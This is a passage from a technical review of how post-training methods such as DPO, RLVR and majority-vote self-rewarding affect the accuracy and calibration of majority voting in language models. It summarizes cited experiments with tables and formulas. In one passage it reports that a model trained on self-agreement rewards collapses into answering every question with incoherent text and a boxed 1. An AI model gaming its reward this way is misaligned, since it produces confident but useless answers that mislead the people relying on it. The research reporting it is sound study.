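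Two direct comparisons point to preference training instead. In Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral experiment, the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the SFT version was better. In the experiment by Xie, Liu and Yao described earlier, SFT improved a model's calibration, but DPO and GRPO made its confidence less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six newer pairs and confirmed that tuned models are less well calibrated, but their results don't show which training stage is responsible, because each pair compares a base model with a finished one.

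Preference training is a more likely cause of overconfident vote shares than SFT. The effect of SFT varies with the data and the number of passes, and SFT sometimes improves calibration. DPO made calibration worse in both direct comparisons, and its objective gives a reason to expect this. But only the Mistral experiment measured the vote shares of final answers at each stage, and it covers a single model family. In Liu's tests, unanimity rose by far the most in the tuned Qwen3-14B, but its developers haven't released a version from between SFT and the later stages, so outside researchers can't tell whether SFT or the later stages caused the rise.

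## The majority vote over the course of a reinforcement learning run

A model's majority vote can improve early in a reinforcement learning run and then get worse, and comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not show this. In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan of Princeton University tested checkpoints from RLVR runs on four models. Single answers became more accurate in all four, but in three the majority vote ended less accurate than before the run. In the fourth, the vote gained four points and then lost nearly all of them.

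### The vote at each checkpoint

The four models were Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The study calls them "base" models before its own training, but they were instruction-tuned versions that had already been through post-training. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of adding RLVR to a tuned model, and doesn't compare tuned models with base models in the sense used here.

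Each run trained only a LoRA adapter, using GRPO with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. It went once through 2,000 problems from the MATH dataset, which took about 500 steps. The researchers did every run with three random seeds. They tested the checkpoints on MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench, Knights & Knaves (logic puzzles about who is lying) and Countdown (combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target). At each checkpoint they drew 160 responses per problem at a temperature of 1. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote in percent, averaged over the five tests.

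| Model | Before the run | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 125 | Step 250 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.3 | 52.2 | 53.7 | 55.3 | 54.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.8 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 55.8 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 53.9 | 51.5 |

Llama's majority-vote accuracy rose from 55.6% before the run to 58.5% at step 125, then fell to 51.5% by the end. Its single-sample accuracy was 29.2% before the run, 30.0% at step 25 and 38.9% at the end. After step 125, single-sample accuracy rose about one more point while majority-vote accuracy fell seven, so a developer who tracked only single-sample accuracy would have had no reason to stop the run.

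The smallest Qwen model also peaked at step 125. It finished 0.3 points above its starting vote, well within the variation between seeds. For the two larger Qwen models, no checkpoint had a better vote than the starting model. RLVR also improved their single answers by only 1.0 and 0.7 points.

GRPO optimizes the average reward of single responses, so any improvement in the majority vote is at most a side effect. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran into this mismatch in *VAA-CSEC*, when they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to correct errors in Chinese sentences. Ordinary GRPO improved the model, but the gain was limited when they took a majority vote over 32 responses. They changed the method to give extra credit to responses that score higher than the group's majority answer.

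### Correlated errors

The Princeton researchers attribute the decline to samples increasingly failing on the same problems. They measured this with *error correlation*. They scored each response 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, then averaged the correlation between these scores over pairs of voters. The voters here are ten samples from the same model.

For independent samples from one model, there is a simple formula. Let p be the chance that a sample is right on a given problem, and p̄ its average over all problems. Then

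error correlation = variance of p across problems ÷ [p̄ × (1 − p̄)].

Suppose a model's average accuracy is 30%. If it has a 30% chance of solving each problem, the correlation is 0. If it has a 60% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, the correlation is 0.09 ÷ 0.21, or 0.43. If it always solves three problems in ten and never solves the others, the correlation is 1, and a majority vote is no more accurate than a single answer.

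| Model | Single-sample accuracy (%) | Error correlation | Voting gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.9 → 36.2 | 0.30 → 0.43 | 22.4 → 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.1 → 45.1 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 19.7 → 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2 → 55.9 | 0.51 → 0.56 | 14.3 → 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2 → 38.9 | 0.27 → 0.46 | 26.4 → 12.6 |

Error correlation rose at every successive checkpoint in all four models. In Llama, it rose from 0.28 at step 25 to 0.46 at the end. Llama's voting gain fell by 13.8 points over the whole run. Better single answers account for a harmless 9.7 points of that loss, and a worse vote accounts for the other 4.1. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, most of the loss came from a worse vote, which accounts for 4.8 points, compared with 1.0 from better single answers.

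Error correlation also rises when a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve, so an increase isn't necessarily bad. Applying the formula to Llama's averages gives a rough check. Before the run, if one sample was right, a second was right about 48% of the time. By the end, this had risen to 67%. If one sample was wrong, a second was wrong about 79% of the time both before and after. Most of the extra correlation therefore seems to come from more consistent success. The measure also doesn't account for which wrong answer a sample gives, so it can't distinguish scattered mistakes from repeated ones.

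With very many votes, the accuracy of the vote approaches the proportion of problems on which the model's most probable answer is right. If training only raised each answer's probability to a power, as in the earlier four-group example, that proportion would stay the same. A real fall in the vote's accuracy means that on some problems a wrong answer has become more probable than the right one. This can happen when training favours one common but faulty chain of thought over many rarer sound ones, or when the model wrongly applies what it learned from other problems. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

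### How large the decline is

Countdown accounts for much of the average loss, and its results varied greatly between seeds. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's majority-vote accuracy there fell from 51.9% to 35.7%, with a standard deviation of 18 points across the three final runs. Without Countdown, this model's average loss shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.9, and Llama's from 4.1 to 3.0. Countdown is also an odd test of majority voting, because a problem can have several correct expressions and the researchers counted each as a different answer.

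On GSM8K, majority-vote accuracy fell in all four models, by 4.0, 1.8, 0.7 and 2.9 points in the order of the tables, and results varied much less between seeds. Llama's also fell by 5.9 points on MATH500, whose problems come from the same source as the training set, so the loss isn't confined to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

The damage depends on how many samples one draws. With 16 votes, the fully trained models were on average level with the starting models. With 160, they were 2.6 points behind. Llama illustrates the reversal:

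| | 16 votes | 160 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 46.6% | 55.6% |
| After the run | 48.4% | 51.5% |

When a model gives the right answer only slightly more often than the most common wrong one, a majority vote over 16 samples often picks the wrong answer by chance, and a vote over 160 corrects many of these errors. The starting model had many such problems, so it gained nine points from the extra samples. The trained model had fewer and gained three. The trained Llama is a reasonable choice for a user who draws 16 samples, but the starting model is the better choice for one who draws 160.

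The researchers also tried discarding each model's less probable responses before counting votes, using a cut-off chosen on other problems. This raised the majority-vote score by about half a point for the starting models but only 0.01 points for the fully trained ones. Correct responses were typically more probable than wrong ones in both groups, but the trained models' responses apparently disagreed too little for the filter to change many results.

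### Splitting the training budget

To test whether concentrating all the training in one model causes the loss, the researchers divided the 2,000 problems at random into 2, 4, 8 or 16 equal parts and trained a separate adapter on each. They call the group an adapter thicket. Together, the adapters use as much data and computation as the single run, and each supplies an equal share of the 160 votes. With 16 adapters, for example, each trains on 125 problems and contributes ten samples.

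The thickets' majority vote scored 0.8 to 6.3 points higher than the single fully trained adapter's in all 16 combinations of model and number of adapters. It beat the starting model in nine of them.

Splitting not only makes the votes come from different adapters but also gives each adapter fewer training steps. The researchers therefore also compared each thicket with the original single run, stopped after about as many steps as one member of the thicket had received. The table gives the vote accuracy in percent for two thicket sizes.

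| Model | Four adapters | Single run stopped at step 125 | Sixteen adapters | Single run stopped at step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.6 | 55.3 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.9 | 67.9 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.8 | 58.5 | 57.0 | 55.8 |

Stopping early recovered most of what the full run had lost. On every model, the majority vote was better at every earlier checkpoint than at the final one. With two or four adapters, thickets and early stopping each won four of eight comparisons. With eight or 16 adapters, thickets won six comparisons against early stopping, tied one and lost one. Thickets led early stopping by an average of only 0.27 points over all 16 comparisons.

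Part of the larger thickets' advantage may come from an imperfect match in training between their members and the single run's checkpoints. Members of a 16-adapter thicket trained for 31 or 32 steps, but the nearest saved checkpoint of the single run was at step 25. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first 5% of training. If that means 5% of each run's length, the single run was still warming up until about step 25, while a thicket member finished warming up within two steps. This would help explain why, on Llama and the smallest Qwen model, members of the 16-adapter thickets kept 63–70% of RLVR's improvement in single answers, while the early checkpoints kept only 8–30%.

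The experiment is good evidence that prolonged training of one adapter damages the vote, but weaker evidence that votes from separately trained adapters are inherently better. Thickets do have a practical advantage over early stopping, which requires labelled problems to find the right step. Varying the number of adapters in a thicket changed its vote by at most one point, as long as there were at least four, whereas the stopped run's vote varied by up to 3.1 points between the corresponding checkpoints. Dividing the problems by subject instead of at random didn't help.

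### Vote share in a run from a base model

The Princeton study measured accuracy and error correlation but not vote share. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, recorded both vote share and accuracy in a run that started from a true base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The paper is mainly about majority-vote rewards, but this run rewarded correct answers. Each step used 16 responses to each of 256 new problems.

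Over 26 steps, the average vote share rose from 0.38 to 0.55. The plurality answer was right on 34% of the problems at the first step and 37% at the last, a difference that could easily be chance with 256 problems per step. The average share therefore went from about four points above accuracy to about 18. The vote left out responses with no readable answer, which were about a third of the total. That proportion was nearly the same at the first and last steps, so it can't explain the rise in vote share.

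The vote did improve on easier problems. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 84.5% by step 20, and single-sample accuracy rose by 26 points. A base model evidently has more to gain from its first steps of RLVR than an instruction-tuned model has from more training. The vote can also improve on one set of problems while the model becomes more overconfident on a harder set.

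As a reinforcement learning run gets longer, more of the training goes to problems the model can already solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set. Problems on which at least seven of eight responses were already correct made up 16% of the training weight early in the run and 64% at the end. After the fifth pass, the model's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%, while its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%. They conclude that the later updates mainly narrow the model's responses. They measured pass@k, not majority votes, but the pattern is another reason to stop training when accuracy on held-out problems levels off.

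### How narrowing spreads to unsolved questions

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos compared models in training with their starting versions and found that the models in training gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions. GRPO gets no signal from a question while every response to it is wrong, so the drop shows that learning on some questions changes the model's answers to others.

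On each pass through the training questions, the model wrote eight responses to every question. The researchers kept a running count of the distinct final answers to each question, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. For comparison, they drew the same number of responses from the starting model, which came to 80 per question from each model after ten passes. They did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, on an easier and a harder set of problems. On questions with no correct response so far, the models in training gave fewer distinct answers than the starting models, even though the training objective included a KL penalty.

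This comparison is weakened by a difference between the two sets of unsolved questions. The models in training solved more questions at first but fewer by the end, so their unsolved sets at that point probably included some easier questions, which tend to attract fewer different answers. The earlier finding that the entropy of final answers falls at every level of difficulty supports the same conclusion without this problem, because it comes from the same questions before and after training.

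Narrowing can spread because all questions share the same parameters. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe the effect of one small update with the approximation

change in log-probability of response B ≈ learning rate × similarity of A and B × advantage of A.

Here A is a response in the training batch and B is a response to another question. The advantage is A's reward relative to its group. The similarity is the dot product of the two responses' gradients, which measures how much an update that makes A more likely also makes B more likely. Suppose a model earns rewards on many counting problems by multiplying the number of options at each step. Training makes that method more likely on other counting problems too, including those where it counts some cases twice. On those problems, the model then gives the same wrong answer more often, even though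 that answer never earned a reward.

Such indirect effects are large. Wilson and colleagues estimated that, with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own responses account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and nearly all of the change comes from the other questions. These effects can help as well as harm, because they are also how a model improves on questions outside its training set.

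Nguyen and colleagues found evidence of harm in Qwen2.5-Math models and a small Llama model. They collected correct responses from each starting model and found that these became less probable, at an increasing rate, as the model trained on other problems. They call this negative interference. They argue that where correct solutions are rare, RLVR strengthens the starting model's most confident response even if it is wrong. The measurement doesn't quite establish this, because a particular response can also become less probable when the model only words the same solution differently. The counts of distinct answers don't have this problem.

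Fewer distinct answers usually mean a larger share for the leading one. Among eight samples, the leading answer has at most four votes if there are five different answers, and at least four if there are only two. On problems the model can't solve, the whole increase in that share is added overconfidence. For example, eight samples might split 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 before training and 5, 2 and 1 afterwards, which raises the leading answer's share from 0.38 to 0.63 even though all eight are wrong both times.

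Whether discrimination also suffers depends on how much the shares rise on solved problems. Song and colleagues' results suggest that a useful difference between solved and unsolved problems can remain. After ordinary GRPO training, a batch of eight responses contained an average of 2.3 distinct answers for questions the model had solved at some point, and 4.8 for those it hadn't. When they added a penalty for repeating an answer within a batch, the average rose to 5.4 for the unsolved questions and didn't change for the solved ones.

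### What small models and short runs can show

The experiments in this section used models with at most eight billion parameters, and the Princeton runs were especially small. Each trained only an adapter, on 16,000 responses. Developers of leading models train on far more problems, and many don't publish their methods. The small runs show that the accuracy of a majority vote can fall while the accuracy of single answers rises, and that single-answer accuracy doesn't show when the fall begins. We can't use them to predict at which step the fall would begin in a much larger run, or how many points it would be.

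The evidence doesn't settle whether scale makes the problem better or worse. Repeated passes over the same problems favour further narrowing, as in Chen and colleagues' run. A broader supply of new problems could teach a model to recognize when its usual answer is wrong, which would make the right answer the most common one more often. Among the Qwen2.5 models in the Princeton study, the largest had the smallest rise in error correlation, but RLVR also improved its single answers least. The largest model may be less prone to the damage, or the training may have changed it very little.

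All the Princeton runs used GRPO without a KL penalty, so they can't show whether a penalty would have preserved the majority vote's accuracy. Song and colleagues used one and still found narrowing, but didn't measure that accuracy.

A developer could repeat the Princeton measurement at any scale by drawing many responses to the same labelled questions at each checkpoint and recording how often the majority answer is correct and what share of the responses it gets. Outside researchers usually can't do this for commercial models because developers release only the finished version.

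## Rewarding the model for agreeing with itself

When training rewards correct answers, a higher vote share is a side effect. Some methods instead reward a response whenever its answer matches the most common one among the model's own samples. Developers can then train on questions without an answer key, and accuracy often improves a great deal. But because training now maximizes vote share directly, a high vote share is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

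### One question with a wrong plurality answer

*TTRL* takes its vote over 64 responses per question, then trains the model on 32 of them with GRPO.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, A, 60% of the time, the right answer, B, 30% of the time, and other wrong answers 10% of the time. Ten responses might include six As, three Bs and one other answer. The six A responses get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the group average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each A response has an advantage of +0.82, and each of the other four, including the three correct ones, has −1.22. If the rewards had come from an answer key, each B response would have had an advantage of +1.53 and each of the others −0.65.

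Drawing more samples only makes the wrong label more consistent. If A and B were the only answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, A would win the majority vote 73% of the time with nine samples and 95% of the time with 65. Wang and colleagues prove that the chance of a less probable answer winning falls exponentially as the number of samples grows.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of repeated updates. With a KL penalty of weight β, reaching the optimum in each round multiplies the odds of the plurality answer by exp(1/β). Even at β = 1, a far stronger penalty than usual, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 4.1 in the first round. Over four rounds, its share rises from 60% to 80%, 92%, 97% and 99%, while the right answer falls from 30% to below 1%. Real updates move only part of the way to each optimum, but He and colleagues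 conclude that A's share still converges to 100% if A remains the plurality answer and training keeps raising its share.

The calculation measures the penalty relative to the current model in each round. If it always used the original model instead, A's share would stop at 80% with β = 1. At the more usual β = 0.1, A's share would still reach 99.997%.

### Gains without an answer key

The method's reported gains are large, even though it looks useless or harmful on any single question where the plurality answer is wrong. *TTRL* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 questions without their answers. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, and that of single answers rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. The trained model's single answers were therefore more accurate than the original model's vote, which couldn't happen if training only made the original plurality answers more frequent.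 Voting's advantage over single answers fell from about 20 points to about two.

The model trained on the same questions it was later tested on, although its scores on other mathematics tests also rose. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish a response. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 26% to 71% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, under a limit of 3,072 tokens. Before training, this model did worse on the easiest problems than on those of medium difficulty, so many of its failures evidently had little to do with mathematics. The method also failed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

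Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, went further and had the model write most of its training questions too, starting from 500 examples. After one round, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 rose from 47.6% to 48.6%, compared with 49.7% after one round of training with true answers to 7,500 problems. The self-rewarded model reached 52.6% after three rounds, but comparing that with a single round on true answers is less fair.

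### Why wrong labels can cancel out

*TTRL* offers one explanation for its success on AIME 2024, where the most frequent answer was initially right on only 37% of the questions but 92% of the rewards were correct. When a label is wrong, only responses that match it and responses that are right get the wrong reward. All other wrong answers correctly get zero. The starting model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of responses, so most rewards were correct by luck.

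This explanation is incomplete. Only wrong responses to such a question get a positive reward, no matter how many of the zero rewards are correct, so the question still trains the model toward a wrong answer. Any benefit has to come from other questions.

Wilson and colleagues develop that idea. Since nearly all of the change in a model's output on a question comes from the rest of the batch, a wrong label barely affects its own question. What matters is whether the wrong labels in a batch push the model in a common direction. For B pushes of typical length s, with an average cosine of ρ between pairs,

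length of the sum = s × √(B × [1 + (B − 1)ρ]).

If the pushes are unrelated, ρ is zero and 400 of them add up to 20 times the length of one, compared with 400 times if they all point the same way. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the pushes from true labels had an average cosine of 0.022 on questions where the plurality answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the errors that voting introduced, the figures were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for random rewards. In batches of more than about 50 questions, the common direction of the true-label pushes dominates the sum, while the errors largely cancel.

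To compare whole updates, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response and computed the update that each kind of reward would produce. Two true-label updates from separate halves of the questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. An update from votes on one half matched a true-label update on the other half almost as well. They then corrected for this sampling noise:

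corrected cosine = votes with true labels ÷ √(true labels with true labels × votes with votes),

where each term is a cosine between updates from different halves. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this is 0.834 ÷ √(0.842 × 0.831), or 0.997. Over five models, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, so on average the two rewards push a model in the same direction. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions with mixed results had a wrong plurality answer. The vote-based update would still have raised the expected accuracy on 82% of them.

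Wilson and colleagues separated the number of reward errors from their pattern by deliberately reversing some of the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They did this either at random or by a rule that took rewards from the longest correct responses and gave them to the shortest wrong ones.

| Rewards reversed | Corrected cosine, random | Corrected cosine, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
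| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors left the direction of the update unchanged even at 30%, while the shared rule eventually turned it away from the true direction. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority-vote rewards to fail where many questions lead to the same mistake, as questions about common misconceptions do. The method from the previous section that counts some cases twice would be another example if it won the vote on many problems.

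### Where true labels stay ahead

Two training runs can push a model in the same direction at each step and still end with different results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in two separate runs on the same questions, one using votes as the reward and the other using true answers. By step 20, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% in the first run and to 84.5% in the second. The accuracy of single answers had risen by 23.7 and 26.2 points, respectively.

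Self-generated labels thus produced about 90% of the improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in the vote. Someone who compared only single answers would think the two rewards were nearly equivalent.

A larger batch should shrink any remaining random error, but doubling the batch size didn't close the gap. Part of the reason may be that errors at different steps are slightly correlated. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards, and their sum grew slightly faster than it would if they were unrelated. This measurement covers only nine steps of one model's training, so it can't show how much the errors add up to in a long run.

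### Improvement followed by collapse

Longer runs can destroy the improvement. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three collections of mathematics problems. On two of them, this method matched training with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy on held-out tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final level reached with true answers. Accuracy then collapsed just as the reward for agreement jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a few incoherent words and a boxed 1.

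Always answering 1 is an optimal policy under the reward, since identical answers always match the plurality answer. Errors also can't cancel in this case, because a tendency to answer 1 earns a reward on every question. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 was far too weak to keep the model from adopting this policy.

He et al. varied the temperature, batch size, number of samples and KL penalty for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also on DAPO. Accuracy eventually declined under nearly all settings, and even a combination of the most stable ones collapsed at around 1,000 steps. Base models were especially fragile. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version with SFT lasted longer. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model collapsed by step 200, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not collapse during the run. A base model's better calibration does not protect it, because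 even with perfect calibration, labels that 30% of samples agree on are wrong 70% of the time.

The number of training questions matters too. He and colleagues trained every run for 600 steps and saw no collapse with 32 or 128 questions, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this happens because a question provides no further signal once all the responses to it agree, so a small set soon stops changing the model. A large set still has questions on which the model can increase its reward by making its responses more uniform.

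He and colleagues also trained on 32 questions chosen because the base model's plurality answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right and agreement was still rising, as in the example of answers A and B. Accuracy nevertheless improved on two other tests. That fits the view that questions mainly affect one another, though better formatting could also explain some of the improvement.

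Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training when performance peaked, a point they found using true answers to 1% of the problems. Training also stayed stable when all the labels came from the original model, because the model being trained could no longer raise its reward by changing which answer won the vote. But Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20 such fixed labels delivered only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for labels from the current model. *TRUER* (2026) instead uses a limited set of labelled questions to train a corrector for unreliable votes. This improved on plain TTRL in every configuration tested but didn't fully match true rewards.

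### What a high share is worth afterwards

Before such training, a large share can indicate that a question is easy for the model, but afterwards it may only indicate that the model trained on the question. Suppose the plurality answer to one question is right and has a share of 0.9, while the plurality answer to another is wrong and has a share of 0.6. After four rounds of the earlier calculation with β = 1, the shares are 0.998 and 0.988. Sixteen samples would then be unanimous 97% of the time for the right answer and 82% of the time for the wrong one, compared with 19% and 0.03% before training. The right answer still has the larger share, but the difference is hard to detect with a practical number of samples.

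Shafayat and colleagues came close to this outcome when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. By the end, the model gave the same answer every time to nearly every question. *TTRL* trained the same model on the same questions, and its labels were rarely right on more than half of them. If the two runs ended similarly, the most common answer's average share was nearly 1 and accuracy was about one half, so almost every wrong answer had as large a share as the right ones.

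In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement, measured as vote share, rose faster and ended higher when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on AIME 2024 with TTRL than when it was trained with true answers.

None of this work reports a calibration error for the finished model's vote share. *TTRL* reports vote share, the accuracy of labels and rewards, and the accuracy of answers. He and colleagues track similar quantities in their main experiments, while Fang and colleagues report only accuracy in their main results. Shafayat and colleagues plotted accuracy against agreement for models before training, but not after. Ma and colleagues' calibration results, described earlier, come from training with true answers and concern a different measure of confidence.

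Wilson and colleagues come closest, because they compared the average reward for agreement with the accuracy of single answers as training reached new questions. The two are equal whenever the plurality answer is right, so any gap comes from agreement on wrong answers. The gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15 when the reward was based on votes and stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 when it was based on true answers. A steady gap doesn't imply calibration, however. In the same true-answer run, as described earlier, the vote share became much higher than the plurality answer's accuracy.

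## The same weights with reasoning switched on and off

Qwen3 models can write a long chain of thought before they answer, or skip it. This makes it possible to test the effect of reasoning with the weights fixed, unlike a comparison of training checkpoints, where the weights change. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that the models made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, but the mistakes that remained were more often identical.

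### How the switch works

With reasoning on, a Qwen3 model writes its chain of thought between two markers before its visible response. To turn reasoning off, the program supplies an empty reasoning block and the model goes straight to the response, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. Both modes use the same parameters, so differences between them can't come from size or pretraining data.

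Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off on 1,171 questions. The questions came from three open-ended mathematics tests (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond (four options) and MMLU-Pro (ten options). Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, at a temperature of 0.6.

The model still does some reasoning with the switch off. On MATH-500, the 8B model's responses averaged about 5,250 tokens with the switch on and 1,200 with it off, and a bare answer needs far fewer than 1,200. The experiment therefore compares long reasoning with short reasoning, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues compared reasoning with direct answers. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) raises the related concern that a Qwen3 model might bypass the switch and use its reasoning ability anyway.

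### Wrong answers that coincide

Althoubi's main measure is the *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one question are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)].

Suppose a model answers the prime-number question eight times and gets the right answer, 77, three times. If the five wrong answers are 78, 78, 58, 75 and 60, the index is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1, and 77 wins the vote. If the wrong answers are instead 78 four times and 58 once, the index is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6, and 78 wins with half the votes. Single-answer accuracy is 3/8 in both cases.

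The table shows the average index over all questions with at least two wrong answers.

| Test | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. The multiple-choice figures are higher partly because there are few wrong options. On a four-option question, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time.

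These averages cover different questions in the two modes. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 questions with reasoning off but to only 25 with reasoning on, and those 25 were presumably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions with at least two wrong answers in both modes. The index was again higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, with a median increase of 0.124.

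The consistent direction is more convincing than any single result. Some comparisons used only about 20 matched questions, and six of the nine matched differences had confidence intervals that included zero. If the switch had no effect, there would be about a one-in-a-thousand chance that ten independent comparisons all favoured reasoning. But these comparisons are not fully independent, because the two models answered the same questions and their training is related. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained the 8B model to imitate larger Qwen3 models.

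A comparison of four other models on MATH-500 gave some support. Two Olmo 3 Think models had indices of 0.48 and 0.71, while two Gemma 3 models without a reasoning mode had 0.41 and 0.44. This is weaker evidence than switching reasoning on and off in the same model, because these models also differ in their training.

Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers on the mathematics tests to 43–65% of the number without it. This is less informative, because the count includes right answers. On MATH-500, reasoning cut the 8B model's wrong answers from about 590 to about 150, which would reduce the number of distinct answers even if the remaining errors were just as scattered.

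### How fewer slips can raise the index

One likely explanation is that long reasoning corrects random slips more easily than misunderstandings. Suppose a model with reasoning off answers a question correctly 30% of the time, misreads it the same way 20% of the time, and makes assorted arithmetic slips the other 50%. If two slips almost never give the same answer, the collision index is (0.2 ÷ 0.7)², or 0.08. Now suppose reasoning cuts the slips to 10% and the other two outcomes grow in proportion, to 54% and 36%. The index rises to (0.36 ÷ 0.46)², or 0.61, but the right answer is still the most common and a vote is more reliable than before.

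If the misreading had started at 30% and the right answer at 20%, the wrong answer's expected vote share would instead rise from 30% to 54%. The change that helps the vote on one question therefore makes a wrong majority look more trustworthy on another. This change would also explain why scattered mistakes make base models underconfident when they reason, while a model that checks its work can repeat its remaining mistakes.

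Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, could not explain why agreement failed to identify the science questions on which voting helps. Althoubi proposes that it failed because reasoning concentrates errors. But the two models Bahuguna tested had not been trained as reasoning models, so switching reasoning on can't explain the failure, although errors repeated for another reason might.

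### Why the voting gains mislead

If reasoning makes errors coincide, we might expect voting to help less. On MATH-500 it appears to:

| Model and mode | First answer | Vote over eight | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
| 8B, on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| 32B, off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |
| 32B, on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |

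The gains are more than three times as large with reasoning off. However, as with Olmo 3 Think on GSM8K, high starting accuracy left less room for improvement with reasoning on. The 8B model could gain at most 5.2 points in that mode. The last column divides each gain by the largest possible gain, and by this measure the two modes are nearly equal. The average is 25% for both the four reasoning models and the four others, so Althoubi concludes that both groups convert a quarter of the available gain.

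That equality is fragile because the 8B model's gain with reasoning is only eight questions out of 500 and depends on which answer came first. Measured against the average accuracy of all eight answers, the 8B model achieved 16% of the possible gain with reasoning and 32% without. For the 32B model, the figures were 26% and 27%. On the other four tests combined, the reasoning models achieved 16% and the others 9%, so the rough equality on MATH-500 doesn't hold generally.

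Althoubi explains the balance by two opposing effects. Reasoning makes errors more likely to coincide, but it leaves fewer questions on which that could change the result. When most samples are right, the right answer wins however the wrong ones are distributed, so the variety of errors can matter only on questions where fewer than half are right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, these made up 37% of questions with reasoning off and 14% with it on.

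The reduction ranged from 1.4-fold on GPQA-Diamond to 6.5-fold on AMC. Weighting the tests by number of questions lowers the overall figure to about 2.2-fold. Some of these questions had no right answer among the eight samples, so no vote could get them right.

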